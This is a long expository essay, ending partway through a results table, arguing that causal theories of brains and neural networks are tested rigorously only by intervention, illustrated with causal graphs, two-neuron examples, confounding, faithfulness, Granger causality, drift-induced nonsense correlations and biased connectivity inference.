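# Why causal theories of neural systems need to be tested by intervention

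## Causal theories, observation and intervention

A causal theory of a neural system, such as a brain, a circuit of neurons or an artificial neural network, describes what would happen to some parts of the system if others changed. Anyone who wants to stop a seizure or correct a network's mistake needs such a theory to know what to change. However, much of the evidence about neural systems comes from observing them undisturbed, and two theories can differ about which part drives which but predict the same observations. According to an old argument, a causal theory is therefore not rigorously tested until it has been tested by intervention, in which an experimenter imposes a change on one part of the system.

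### Neurons, recordings and artificial units

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells at junctions called synapses. When its inputs push its voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond that travels down its output fibre and raises or lowers the chance that the next cells fire. A circuit is a set of neurons that affect one another in this way. Jorgenson, Newsome and colleagues (2015) estimate in *The BRAIN Initiative* that a mouse brain has roughly 100 million neurons and a human brain roughly 100 billion, and that functional circuits contain thousands or millions.

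A recording measures neural activity over time. Fine electrodes pick up the electrical signal directly, and optical sensors turn a cell's activity into light that a microscope can detect. Both methods miss many cells. Jorgenson and colleagues report that researchers have recorded thousands of neurons at once in the vertebrate retina, but only the cells that send the retina's output to the brain, not the bipolar and amacrine cells that process the signal first. This matters for causal questions because an unrecorded cell may be driving the recorded ones.

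The units of an artificial neural network are much simpler than biological neurons. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation for that input, and it feeds into later units. The network is a computer program, so a researcher can read every activation and overwrite any of them during a calculation, neither of which anyone can do for a whole mammalian brain.

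### What makes a theory causal

Suppose an animal chooses between left and right, and a cluster of cells fires strongly before most choices to the right. The statement "These cells are active when the animal chooses right" summarizes the recordings, and it stays true even if the cells have no effect on the choice. "These cells drive the choice" is a causal theory, because it implies that silencing the cells, or forcing them to fire, would change the animal's choices.

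Neuroscientists mean different things by "cause". The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* distinguishes production causes, which are physical events that drive other events, such as a burst of spikes, from dependence causes, which are standing features of the system, such as the pattern of its synapses. The effect of a burst depends on the wiring. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2023), in *Claim causality with clarity*, complain that this double usage makes causal analyses hard to compare. A definition in terms of change covers both senses, because one can ask what would happen if the burst were absent or the synapses were weaker.

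A causal graph is a drawing of such a theory. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from one variable to another when changing the first, with the rest of the graph held fixed, would change the second. Call the activity of the cells X and the choice Y. The theory that the cells drive the choice is X → Y. A rival theory has a third variable, U, the activity of some other brain area that settles the choice and also sends the cells a copy of its signal: X ← U → Y. There is no arrow from X to Y in the rival graph, yet X and Y go together on nearly every trial. U is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together though neither affects the other. (Circuits contain loops, which seem to spoil the picture. The usual remedy is to treat a neuron's activity at each moment as a separate variable, so that arrows run only forward in time.)

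### Seeing and doing

The undated note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, which summarises a scheme from Judea Pearl's book *Causality* (2000), sorts questions into three layers by the kind of information needed to answer them. The bottom layer contains questions about association, such as how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss, which a shop can answer from its sales records. The middle layer contains questions about intervention, such as what would happen if the shop doubled its price. The shop cannot answer that from past sales alone, because customers may behave differently under the new price. The top layer contains counterfactual questions about particular past events, such as whether the aspirin stopped this headache.

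P(y | x) is the probability of y among cases where X is observed to equal x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone sets X to x, whatever its value would otherwise have been. In the graph, setting X removes every arrow that points into X and leaves the other arrows unchanged.

Some invented numbers show how far the two can part. Say the cells are active on half of all trials, and the animal goes right on 90% of those trials and on 10% of the others. If the cells drive the choice, then forcing them to fire gives 90% rightward choices, the same figure as in the recordings. Now take the rival theory, in which U is "on" in half of the trials, the cells copy U exactly, and the animal goes right 90% of the time when U is on and 10% when it is off. The recordings look identical. But an electrode that forces the cells to fire does nothing to U, which is still on in only half the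 trials, so the animal goes right in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of them. In symbols, when U is the only confounder,

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, u) P(u)

where both sums run over the values of U. The formulas differ only in the last factor. Finding the cells active is evidence that U is on, so seeing shifts the weights on U. Making the cells active is no evidence about U, and the weights stay where they were.

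An experiment can control one variable while only observing the one a theory is about. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, say the key to causal inference is randomisation, by which they mean setting a variable independently of the others. They imagine a marmoset that judges the direction of a sound while electrodes record along its auditory pathway. The experimenter picks the direction at random, so any dependence of the neurons or the judgement on the sound is causal. The relation between the neurons and the judgement remains a correlation, because the experimenter did not set the neurons' activity. The experiment therefore provides only passive observation for a theory about what those neurons do.

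Direct stimulation has a similar problem. In a second imagined case from Jazayeri and Afraz, an experimenter randomises the spiking of cells that project from area A of a mouse's brain to area B, and both area B's activity and the mouse's behaviour change. The experimenter can infer that the stimulated cells influence both, but not that area B influences the behaviour, because the stimulation may have affected the behaviour by another route.

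### The argument

With these terms in hand, the case for intervention runs as follows.

1. A causal theory implies claims about what would happen under changes to the system.
2. Rival causal theories can predict the same passive data.
3. An intervention can separate such rivals, because it cuts a part off from its usual causes.
4. A rigorous test of a theory is one that the theory would probably fail if it were false.

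Conclusion: researchers test a causal theory rigorously only when they check its predictions under perturbation.

In the example of the animal choosing left or right, the theory that the cells drive the choice and the theory that they merely copy it predict exactly the same recordings. The recordings would match the driver theory even if it were false, so they cannot test it against the copying theory. Stimulating the cells to force them to fire can test it, because the driver theory predicts about 90 rightward choices in 100 stimulated trials, whereas the chance of seeing 80 or more is below one in a billion if the cells merely copy.

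The claim that only intervention can rigorously test a causal theory is contested. The premises show that recordings sometimes fail to separate rival theories and that interventions sometimes succeed, but not that nothing else could. For example, a recording in which the cells always fired *after* the animal had moved would refute the theory that they drive the movement, without any intervention. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* rules out predicting the effects of interventions from statistical data alone, but allows that a researcher who already has a causal graph can sometimes calculate those effects. Wang and colleagues describe methods that estimate causal effects from observational data, all of which rely on strong assumptions, such as that the researcher has measured every confounder. So the dispute is largely about whether such assumptions are ever secure enough in a neural system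 to support a rigorous test.

### Where the argument comes from

The preference for experiment over observation is much older than neuroscience. In *The new Organon* (1620), Bacon objected that the natural histories of his day catalogued species but contained no experiments. He wrote that nature's secrets show themselves "more readily under the vexations of art than when they go their own way", as a man's character shows when he is in trouble. This is closer to a maxim than an argument, because Bacon gives no reason here why undisturbed nature should reveal less.

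Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that observation without experiment can establish sequences and coexistences but "cannot prove causation". Even if one thing always precedes another, both might be successive results of some further cause, as day and night are, a problem now called confounding. The way to find out is to produce the first thing artificially and see whether the second follows. Mill made two qualifications that people often omit when they cite him. He limited the claim to observation unaided by deduction from known laws. He also saw "no real logical distinction" between observation and experiment as such. He thought a natural instance was worth as much as a laboratory one if the circumstances varied in the right way and the investigator knew what they were, but in practice natural instances seldom meet these conditions. Mill counted physiology and the study of the mind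 among the sciences in which experiment had very limited range.

Physiologists had been experimenting on the brain for decades, but their results were misleading. In *Ueber die elektrische Erregbarkeit des Grosshirns* ("On the electrical excitability of the cerebrum"), Fritsch and Hitzig (1870) list a series of physiologists who had applied electrical or other stimuli to the cerebral hemispheres of frogs, rabbits and other animals and seen no muscle move. The French physiologist Flourens had cut the cerebrum away slice by slice, mostly in birds, and found that perception and will faded evenly wherever he began. He concluded that the hemispheres work as a whole, with no separate regions for separate faculties. Fritsch and Hitzig remark that hardly any question in science had seemed so completely settled.

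Hitzig had accidentally reopened the question of whether the cerebrum could be excited electrically. When he passed current through the back of people's heads, he noticed that their eyes moved, and with some adjustments he got the same movements by passing it through the temples. Either the current was leaking down to the base of the brain or the cerebrum was excitable after all. To find out which, he and Fritsch opened the skulls of dogs, the first of them without anaesthetic, and touched the exposed surface with two platinum wires that ended in tiny knobs 2 to 3 millimetres apart. They kept the current so weak that a person could only just feel it on the tongue. At certain small spots towards the front of the hemisphere, this current contracted a particular group of muscles on the opposite side of the body. Moving the electrodes slightly could change the extension of a leg into flexion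 or rotation. With a stronger current, more muscles joined in and the pattern blurred. The spots varied so little from dog to dog that Fritsch and Hitzig could repeatedly find a chosen one through a single small hole in the skull.

Clinical observation also suggested that the cortex could produce movement. As *A robust role for motor cortex* recounts, the neurologist Hughlings Jackson had watched epileptic fits that began on one side of the body and spread in order from one part to the next. He linked them to local damage he found in the patients' brains after death, and proposed that uncontrolled excitation of the cortex caused the spasms. In the dog experiments, researchers could produce movement at will by stimulating the cortex, which Hughlings Jackson could not do with his patients. Krug, Salzman and Waddell (2015), in *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity*, point out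 that all this happened long before anyone could record cortical activity well enough to correlate it with anything. But intervention can also mislead, since many earlier experimenters had stimulated the cerebrum, seen no effect, and confidently drawn a false conclusion.

The modern form of the demand comes from the BRAIN Initiative, which President Obama launched to develop new tools for neuroscience. The National Institutes of Health convened a working group of neuroscientists to plan it, and Jorgenson and colleagues, who were members, summarise the group's final report of June 2014. One of the report's seven priorities is titled "Demonstrating causality". They write that observing natural activity during behaviour yields hypotheses about what the activity is for, but "causal tests of such hypotheses require direct manipulation of the underlying activity patterns". They had in mind optogenetics,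 which uses genes to place light-sensitive channels or pumps in chosen types of cell so that light can excite or silence them. They also looked forward to experiments in which researchers record a population of neurons during a complex behaviour and then immediately manipulate the same neurons to test whether they helped cause it.

"Require" has the same role in that sentence as "only" has in the numbered argument, and the group assumes that neuroscientists agree on this requirement, without offering proof. A decade later, the programme's goals have shifted towards treatment. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* (2025), a research roadmap, claims that scientists can now "watch and control brain activity", and one of its ten-year goals is a set of therapies that adjust particular circuits in patients with chronic brain disorders.

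## Why different mechanisms can produce the same data

The case for intervention depends on its second premise, that rival causal theories can predict the same passive data. An example with two neurons is enough to prove that this can happen. It is harder to say how often it happens, and whether a researcher who already knows something about the circuit can tell which theory is correct.

### Two neurons and three theories

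Suppose an experimenter records two neurons, A and B, over many short time windows, and writes 1 when a neuron fires in a window and 0 when it does not. Each neuron fires in half of the windows, and the two agree in 90% of them. The four possible outcomes then have these probabilities:

P(A=1, B=1) = 0.45 and P(A=0, B=0) = 0.45

P(A=1, B=0) = 0.05 and P(A=0, B=1) = 0.05

One theory is that A drives B. A fires at random in half of the windows, and B matches A 90% of the time and does the opposite the other 10%. Both neurons then fire in 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the windows, and A fires alone in 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. By the same calculation, neither fires in 0.45 and B fires alone in 0.05. All four probabilities match the recordings. The theory that B drives A fits equally well, because swapping A and B leaves the four probabilities unchanged.

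A third theory has no connection between A and B. An unrecorded cell H fires half the time, and A and B each match H with probability q, independently of each other. A then fires without B in q(1 − q) of the windows. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives q ≈ 0.947, and both neurons fire in 0.5q² + 0.5(1 − q)² = 0.45 of the windows, as required. The three theories are observationally equivalent, meaning they predict exactly the same passive data.

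They make different predictions about what happens when the experimenter forces one of the neurons to fire.

| Theory | How often B fires after do(A=1) | How often A fires after do(B=1) |
|---|---|---|
| A drives B | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B drives A | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden cell drives both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Forcing A alone cannot tell "B drives A" from the hidden cell, so the experimenter has to force B as well.

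*When Two Become One* (Chicharro and Ledberg, 2012) describes a laboratory example with two excitatory neurons, A and B, in which B's voltage rises briefly after each spike in A. This could happen because A excites B or because both cells receive the same input. An experimenter can inject current into A to find out which.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) examine how general the problem is in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They start from a structural causal model, which consists of a function for each observed variable and a probability distribution over unobserved background factors. Each function computes its variable's value from other variables and the background factors. In the theory that A drives B, the background factors could be a fair coin that determines whether A fires and a biased coin that determines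 whether B matches A or does the opposite.

One can use a single model of this kind to answer questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals, the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. For association, one runs the functions unchanged and counts the outcomes. For intervention, one replaces A's function with a constant, such as 1, and counts again. For a counterfactual, one runs the original and altered functions on the same coin tosses and compares the results for the same window.

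Interventions cannot answer every counterfactual question. Suppose neuron A drives neuron B in one of two ways. In the first, B copies A in 90% of time windows and does the opposite in the other 10%. In the second, B copies A in 80% of windows, fires regardless of A in 10%, and stays silent regardless in 10%. Either way, B fires 90% of the time when A is forced on and 10% of the time when A is forced off. But in a window where both neurons fired, B would certainly have been silent without A's firing under the first mechanism, while under the second the probability is 0.8/0.9, or about 89%.

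The causal hierarchy theorem is about whether facts at one level ever determine the facts at a higher one. Write M ∼ᵢ M′ when two models of the same observed variables agree on every probability at level i. For a true model M\*, level j *collapses* to a lower level i if

M\* ∼ᵢ M implies M\* ∼ⱼ M, for every model M.

Level j collapses to level i if anyone who knew all the facts at level i could work out all the facts at level j. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has measure zero. The levels "almost always" stay distinct in the sense that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of collapsing. Collapse is still possible. For example, if neuron A fires on a coin toss and neuron B always copies A, experiments on the two neurons determine every counterfactual about them.

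For passive data, however, the word "almost" is unnecessary. The intervention level *never* collapses to the association level, and the proof is a general version of the hidden-cell theory. If the observed variables depend on one another at all, one can construct a model in which a single hidden variable sets all of them, with probabilities chosen to match the recordings. In that model, forcing one observed variable never changes another. (If the true system already works like that, a model in which the variables drive one another serves as the rival.)

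If the observed variables are independent, one can add an influence between them that never shows in undisturbed activity. An example from the same work can be adapted to neurons. Suppose two fair coins are tossed in each time window. Neuron A fires when the coins match, and neuron B fires when the first coin is heads, so the two neurons are uncorrelated. Suppose we then add a connection that lets A make B fire, but only when the first coin is tails and the second is heads. The connection never operates in the undisturbed circuit, because A is silent whenever the coins differ. But forcing A to fire raises B's rate from 50% to 75%. An experimenter who finds no correlation between two neurons therefore cannot conclude that neither affects the other.

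An effect estimated from passive data can even have the wrong direction. In an invented medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But 25% of patients would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if no one did. The drug looks helpful because doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that appears only in patients with natural resistance to the disease.

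The theorem establishes that passive data alone are never enough to answer every causal question, though they may be enough to answer some. One rival model is enough to prevent a collapse, even if it is biologically absurd, such as a model in which a single hidden variable determines the activity of every neuron in a brain. Researchers who want to rule out the rivals therefore need knowledge from another source.

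### Why more recordings do not help

A longer recording would not necessarily show which mechanism produced the data. Suppose the circuit may contain both a connection from A to B and a hidden cell that drives both. A fires in half of the windows, and forcing it to fire in those windows would change nothing. Both cells fire in 0.45 of all windows. In the other half, A is silent, so the recordings don't show what B would have done if A had fired. B might have fired in all of those windows or in none of them, so P(B=1 | do(A=1)) could be anything from 0.45 to 0.95.

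With 100 independent windows, the experimenter can estimate the figure of 0.45 to within about 0.1, and with a million, to within about 0.001. But the range for the causal effect remains half a unit wide, because more windows only reduce the uncertainty about the joint probabilities, which are exactly the same under all the rival theories.

In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) ask whether data could ever confirm the assumptions that would narrow the range. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some sequence of statistical tests accepts it with probability approaching 1 when it is true and keeps the probability of accepting it below a fixed bound when it is false. The verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets in the weak topology, which describes when probability distributions are close to one another. A set is open if, for every distribution in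 it, all sufficiently close distributions are also in it.

They confirm that passive data never determine all the effects of interventions. They also prove that the cases in which interventions determine all the counterfactuals form a *meager* set, one built from countably many pieces that are each full of holes. Such a set contains no open set except the empty one, so no assumption strong enough to license counterfactual conclusions from experiments in general can be verified, even by experiment. This remains true if the researcher knows the time order of the variables.

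That result concerns the step from interventions to counterfactuals, but the step from passive data to interventions needs no topology. If two models predict the same recordings, those recordings cannot support an assumption that rules out one of them.

Recording the hidden cell H would help by providing a different kind of data. As Chicharro and Ledberg explain, if H is the only link between A and B, A and B are independent among windows in which H fires and among those in which it does not. If A also drives B, some dependence remains. However, that remaining dependence could also come from another hidden cell.

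### What patterns of independence reveal

The main objection to the premise is that researchers can often draw causal conclusions from passive data if they make assumptions about the system. For this reason, Bareinboim and colleagues insist that their theorem is not an impossibility result. Researchers usually exclude some models in advance and use the data to choose among the rest.

Recording three neurons instead of two can rule out more causal structures, but several may still fit the data. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, compares the chain X → Z → Y, the reversed chain X ← Z ← Y, and the fork X ← Z → Y. In all three, X and Y vary together but are independent among cases with the same value of Z, so no test of independence can tell these structures apart. In the collider X → Z ← Y, by contrast, X and Y are independent overall but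 dependent given Z. Suppose X and Y each fire on half of the occasions, independently, and Z fires if at least one of them does. Across all occasions, knowing whether X fired does not help predict Y. But among occasions when Z fired, a silent X means that Y must have fired, while an active X leaves Y's chance of firing at one half.

Verma and Pearl turned this into a general rule, which *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* (2021) uses. Two causal graphs without loops imply the same independences exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and contain the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined to each other. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent. If the variables are categorical, like "fires" and "silent", or follow a Gaussian distribution, passive data cannot separate Markov-equivalent graphs without a further assumption.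 A → B and A ← B are equivalent because both join the same pair and neither has a collider. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) gives this pair as an example of graphs that interventions can separate but observations cannot.

The method therefore yields a set of candidate graphs in which only some arrows are settled. In brains, even the settled arrows are doubtful. If one unrecorded cell drives X and Z, and another drives Y and Z, the recordings show the same pattern as the collider, although neither X nor Y affects Z. Feedback is also a problem, because the rule applies only to graphs without loops. Treating each moment as a separate variable removes the loops only if the recording is fast enough. If two cells excite each other several times within a single frame of a microscope's film, no loop-free graph of the frames exists.

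### When effects cancel

Inferring a causal graph from statistical independences also requires *faithfulness*, the assumption that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. Without this assumption, two neurons that look unconnected might still be connected, because one could affect the other along two routes whose effects cancel.

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, work through a case with three variables. X₁ affects X₂ with strength a₁₂ and X₃ with strength a₁₃, and X₂ affects X₃ with strength a₂₃. With random noise of variance 1 in each variable, the covariance of X₁ and X₃ is

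cov(X₁, X₃) = a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃.

Suppose the first cell excites the third directly with strength 0.3. It also excites the second cell with strength 0.5, and the second inhibits the third with strength −0.6. The covariance between the first and third cells is then 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, so they are uncorrelated even though the first affects the third by both routes.

The standard defence is that exact cancellation has measure zero among the possible connection strengths. Uhler and colleagues accept this but show that it helps little with finite data, where a correlation close to zero looks the same as zero. They counted a system as a failure if any correlation that should be visible fell below a small threshold. Failures took up a surprisingly large share of the possible strengths, even with ten variables, about two neighbours for each, and a threshold of 0.01. They also note that if a researcher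 knows the time order of the three variables in the example, the problem reduces to testing each connection separately, and faithfulness is no longer a concern.

A more serious objection is that some systems cancel effects because that is their function. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, points out that a control system holds some variable constant against disturbances. For example, when a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, the outdoor temperature and the heater both strongly affect the room's temperature, but neither correlates with it because it hardly changes. Meanwhile, the heater's output closely follows the outdoor temperature, although the only causal link between them runs through the room. These patterns persist when the system's parameters change, so the measure-zero defence fails. Kennaway concludes that methods that require faithfulness do not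 apply to such systems. Since brains regulate blood pressure, gaze, breathing and much else by feedback, this objection matters more in neuroscience than chance cancellation does. Unrecorded cells add to the problem, because the cancelling route may run through an inhibitory cell that no electrode has picked up.

### Using the shape of the noise

Under some assumptions, passive data are enough to determine which of two variables affects the other. Ibeling and Icard cite a result of Shimizu and colleagues that such data identify the whole causal model if effects are linear and each variable has its own independent, non-Gaussian noise.

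Let A and N be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let B = A + N, so that A drives B and N is noise. If we try to explain A from B instead, the best straight line is A = B/2, which leaves a remainder of (A − N)/2. This remainder is 0 when B is 2 or −2, but 1 or −1 when B is 0. Because the remainder depends on B, it cannot be independent noise, and the theory that B drives A fails. If A and N were both Gaussian, the remainder would be independent of B, and both directions would fit. For Gaussian variables, assuming that all the noise terms have equal variance can also identify the direction, as *Equivalence class selection of categorical graphical models* notes.

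The method doesn't help with the two on-off neurons in the original example, because the noise that makes one cell disagree with the other in 10% of windows is independent of the supposed driver in either direction. It is more promising for recordings with graded values, but a neuron with a firing threshold is not linear. Hidden common input violates the requirement that the noise be independent, and Ibeling and Icard state that once models with such input are allowed, passive data can never determine any model. The original result also excludes loops.

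### Using time order

To infer causes from recordings, neuroscientists most naturally rely on timing, since causes come before their effects. *From calcium imaging to graph topology* (Blevins, Bassett and colleagues, 2022) describes the common version of this approach, Granger causality. Unit x Granger-causes unit y if the pasts of x and y together predict y better than the past of y alone. Researchers have used the method on recordings from the brains of zebrafish larvae to trace the flow of information between hearing areas, and the results agreed with earlier anatomical studies. This agreement supports the method, though it came from areas where the anatomy was already available as a check.

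Knowing that A always fires before B would rule out one of the three original theories, that B drives A, but not the theory that a hidden cell, H, drives both. Suppose H fires or stays silent at random every millisecond, and its signal reaches A one millisecond later and B two milliseconds later. B's own past is then useless for predicting B, while A's past predicts it perfectly. Granger's test would indicate as strongly as possible that A drives B, even though forcing A to fire would have no effect on B.

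Unrecorded neurons are a bigger problem in some animals than in others. Blevins and colleagues report that researchers can record every neuron of the worm *C. elegans* and about 80% of the neurons of a zebrafish larva. The assumption that nothing relevant is missing is therefore closer to true in the worm than in a mouse. But a microscope that takes a few images of the brain each second cannot show which of two spikes a few milliseconds apart came first. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) proposes a new method for analyzing such recordings and lists other obstacles for existing methods, including nonlinear activity, short recordings and interactions that unfold over several timescales at once.

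Feedback loops raise a different problem, which would remain even if every cell were recorded with perfect time resolution. Chicharro and Ledberg distinguish whether a connection exists from how large its effect is in the brain's natural activity. They argue that the second question has an answer only if observing x and setting x give the same probabilities for y, or P(y | x) = P(y | do(x)). This holds when y has no influence back on x and nothing else drives both. But they point out that many brain areas are connected in both directions. In that case, the past activity of each area helps drive the present activity of both, and the equality fails. One can still ask what each area does given the recent past of both, but no single number measures how much of one area's ongoing activity the other causes.

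## Models that fit neural activity but get the mechanism wrong

The rival theories in the proofs are often contrived, but common methods for analysing neural recordings also produce wrong mechanisms that fit the data well, sometimes even when the researcher has data from every cell.

### Correlations between drifting signals

Some correlations in neural data reflect no causal link, not even a common cause. Firing rates and behaviour both drift slowly over a recording session, and two drifting signals often rise or fall together by chance. The statistician Udny Yule named such correlations "nonsense correlations" in 1926.

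Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons over 200 trials of a task. The neurons' firing rates drifted at random and were unrelated to the simulated behaviour. He used linear regression to predict the behaviour from the ten rates and applied the usual significance test. The relation was significant in all 1,000 simulations. The test treats the 200 trials as independent, but a slowly drifting neuron has nearly the same rate on neighbouring trials, so the session contains far less evidence than 200 independent trials would.

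Equipment drift can have the same effect. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a task in which a stimulus is more likely to appear on one side for about 100 trials and then on the other. If the electrode shifts after a first block of "left" trials and stops picking up a neuron, that neuron will seem to fire only in left blocks.

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, showed how large the problem can be in real recordings. He used public data to compare the firing rates of 40,010 neurons from 58 mice, minute by minute, with the price of Bitcoin at the time. The correlation was significant for 70.5% of the neurons, but for only 4.9% when random numbers replaced the price, which is about the 5% expected by chance. After a strict correction for the number of tests, 34.7% were still significant. Another common check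 is to shuffle the prices many times and test whether the real correlation is stronger than the shuffled ones. This left 41.5% significant, because shuffling destroys the slow trend that produced the correlation.

Two methods from Harris worked much better. Comparing each neuron with prices from other dates reduced the figure to 5.6%, and comparing it with prices from earlier and later in the same session reduced it to 4.2%. A still simpler method is available to experimenters who set a variable at random, such as the order of the blocks. They can generate new orders by the same rule and check whether the neurons predict the real order better than the generated ones. Harris notes that, of the methods he describes, only this one can show causation. As in the marmoset experiment, it can show only that the randomised variable affects the neurons, not the reverse.

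Correcting for drift also does not remove confounding. Repeating an experiment tends to eliminate a nonsense correlation, but not one due to a shared cause. Harris imagines a series of sessions with one animal in which recording quality and the animal's performance both decline. Neural activity and performance would then be correlated across sessions, and a test that correctly handled drift within each session would still detect a relation.

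### Wiring inferred from activity

Mapping the connections in a brain under a microscope is slow and expensive, so researchers often try to infer them from activity. They fit a model in which each neuron's activity depends on that of the others, and treat the fitted strengths as estimates of the connections. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, examined how well this works when neurons strongly affect one another in loops. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) reports that the estimates were biased no matter how much data was used, even with access to every neuron. The typical error was to infer connections that did not exist.

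An invented example shows how this can happen without any hidden cell. Suppose neuron A drives neuron B, and B alone drives neuron C, so that C's activity always equals B's. B's activity is A's activity plus some independent variation with variance v. The microscope measures A and C perfectly but adds an error of variance 0.1 to its reading of B. The best linear prediction of C is then

C ≈ [v/(v + 0.1)] × (reading of B) + [0.1/(v + 0.1)] × A.

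If v is 1, A receives a weight of only about 0.09. As v falls, A and B become more tightly correlated and A's weight rises, to 0.5 when v is 0.1 and about 0.91 when v is 0.01. In the last case, a researcher who ignored the measurement error would conclude that A drives C almost directly. More data would make the estimated weights more precise without correcting that conclusion.

If the model were correct, B would fully account for the correlation between A and C. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes the failure to a mismatch between the process that generates the data and the model that researchers fit to it, and calls such a mismatch inevitable in the real world. Sources of mismatch include measurement error and fitting a linear model to neurons that respond nonlinearly.

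Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, found signs of a similar error in recordings from visual cortex, auditory cortex and the hippocampus, an area involved in memory and navigation. Common methods overestimated how much neurons influence one another and underestimated the influence of outside variables such as the stimulus. When unrecorded activity makes neurons vary together, the fitted model treats some of that shared variation as connections. Earlier studies found that the stimulus seems to matter much less once a model includes connections between neurons. Sachdeva and colleagues show that inference errors alone can produce this result. Nobody knows the true influences in the real recordings, so the evidence there comes from comparing the common methods with their own improved method,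 which they validated on simulated data.

When some of a circuit's cells go unrecorded, a model can also misrepresent how the circuit holds information. Many theories of memory rely on attractors, which are states, or sets of states, to which a network's activity returns after a small disturbance. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian et al., 2024) showed that models fitted to only some of a circuit's cells can have attractors that the circuit lacks.

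Suppose a signal passes along a chain of unrecorded cells, each of which is briefly active and excites a recorded cell, A. On some trials the signal is weak and keeps A at about 5 spikes per second, and on others it is strong and keeps A at about 20. If the recording ends before the signal reaches the end of the chain, A seems to hold one of two steady rates. A model that predicts A's activity from A's past activity will therefore have two attractors, at 5 and 20. But if an experimenter forced A from 5 up to 20 and then stopped, A would fall straight back to 5, because the chain would still be supplying the weak signal. The model predicts that A would stay at 20. Experimenters test for attractors in living animals by perturbing activity in this way.

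### False connections in a simulated fish

Researchers rarely know enough about a real brain's wiring to check whether a fitted model is right. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) avoids this problem by using a simulated zebrafish larva that swims and turns in response to moving patterns. In its circuit, eight units in a visual area called the early pretectum feed 24 units in the late pretectum, which feed four units that control swimming. The late pretectal units have no connections with one another.

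They simulated the fish's responses to four patterns of motion, used three for fitting and kept the fourth for a final test. A language model wrote and repeatedly revised programs that predict the activity of all 36 units from their previous state, the visual input and whether the fish is swimming. Activity ranges from 0 to 1, and the best program's average error was 0.00005 on new stretches of the three patterns used for fitting and 0.14 on the fourth pattern.

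This program had largely missed the connections from the early to the late pretectum. It relied instead on connections among the late pretectal units, but the simulated fish has no such connections. A likely reason for the error is that early pretectal activity changes slowly, by at most about 1% of the distance to its target each millisecond. Late pretectal activity in one millisecond therefore predicts late pretectal activity in the next very well, even though the first does not affect the second.

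Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with information about which connections exist, but not their strengths or whether they excite or inhibit. The best program's error on the fourth pattern fell to 0.00027, and a measure of the error in its connections fell from 8.33 to 0.26. The program also recovered which connections from the early to the late pretectum were excitatory, which were inhibitory, and their relative strengths. The result is impressive, but the wiring information had already excluded the false connections among late pretectal units, so the search did not have to rule them out.

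A model with the true mechanism can predict neural activity poorly if it lacks the circuit's input. When Lueckmann and colleagues ran the fish's real equations without the visual input, the forecasts were less accurate than simply predicting that activity would stay at its average. The circuit falls silent without input, but it was active in the recordings because the fish was watching moving patterns. A researcher who recorded the neurons but not what the fish saw, and ranked models by predictive accuracy, would have rejected the correct one.

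### Accurate hidden variables, inaccurate dynamics

A model might seem more trustworthy if its internal variables matched the real ones. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested this with the best-known equations in neuroscience. In 1952, Hodgkin and Huxley explained the spike of a squid's giant nerve fibre with three variables that they could not observe directly but inferred from experiments that controlled the fibre's voltage. These variables, called gates, determine how easily sodium and potassium ions cross the membrane. If x is any of the three gates, n, m or h, and V is the voltage, then

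dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x)/τ(V).

Each gate moves towards a target, x∞, that depends on the voltage, and τ sets how slowly it gets there.

Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 recordings from these equations. In some they set the current and recorded the voltage, and in others they did the reverse. They then trained models to use 15 milliseconds of current and voltage to predict the response over the next 20 milliseconds. The main model had between one and six hidden variables of its own and never received the values of the gates. After training, they fitted a decoder to estimate those values from the model's hidden variables and the voltage.

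They scored the decoder with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always guessing the average. With three hidden variables, it scored 0.995 on the kinds of protocol used in training but only 0.378 on new kinds. The table compares the scores on new protocols with results for the fastest gate, m, when the experimenter sets the voltage.

| Hidden variables in the model | All gates, new protocols (R²) | Value of m (R²) | Rate of change of m (R²) |
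|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.378 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.806 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.841 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

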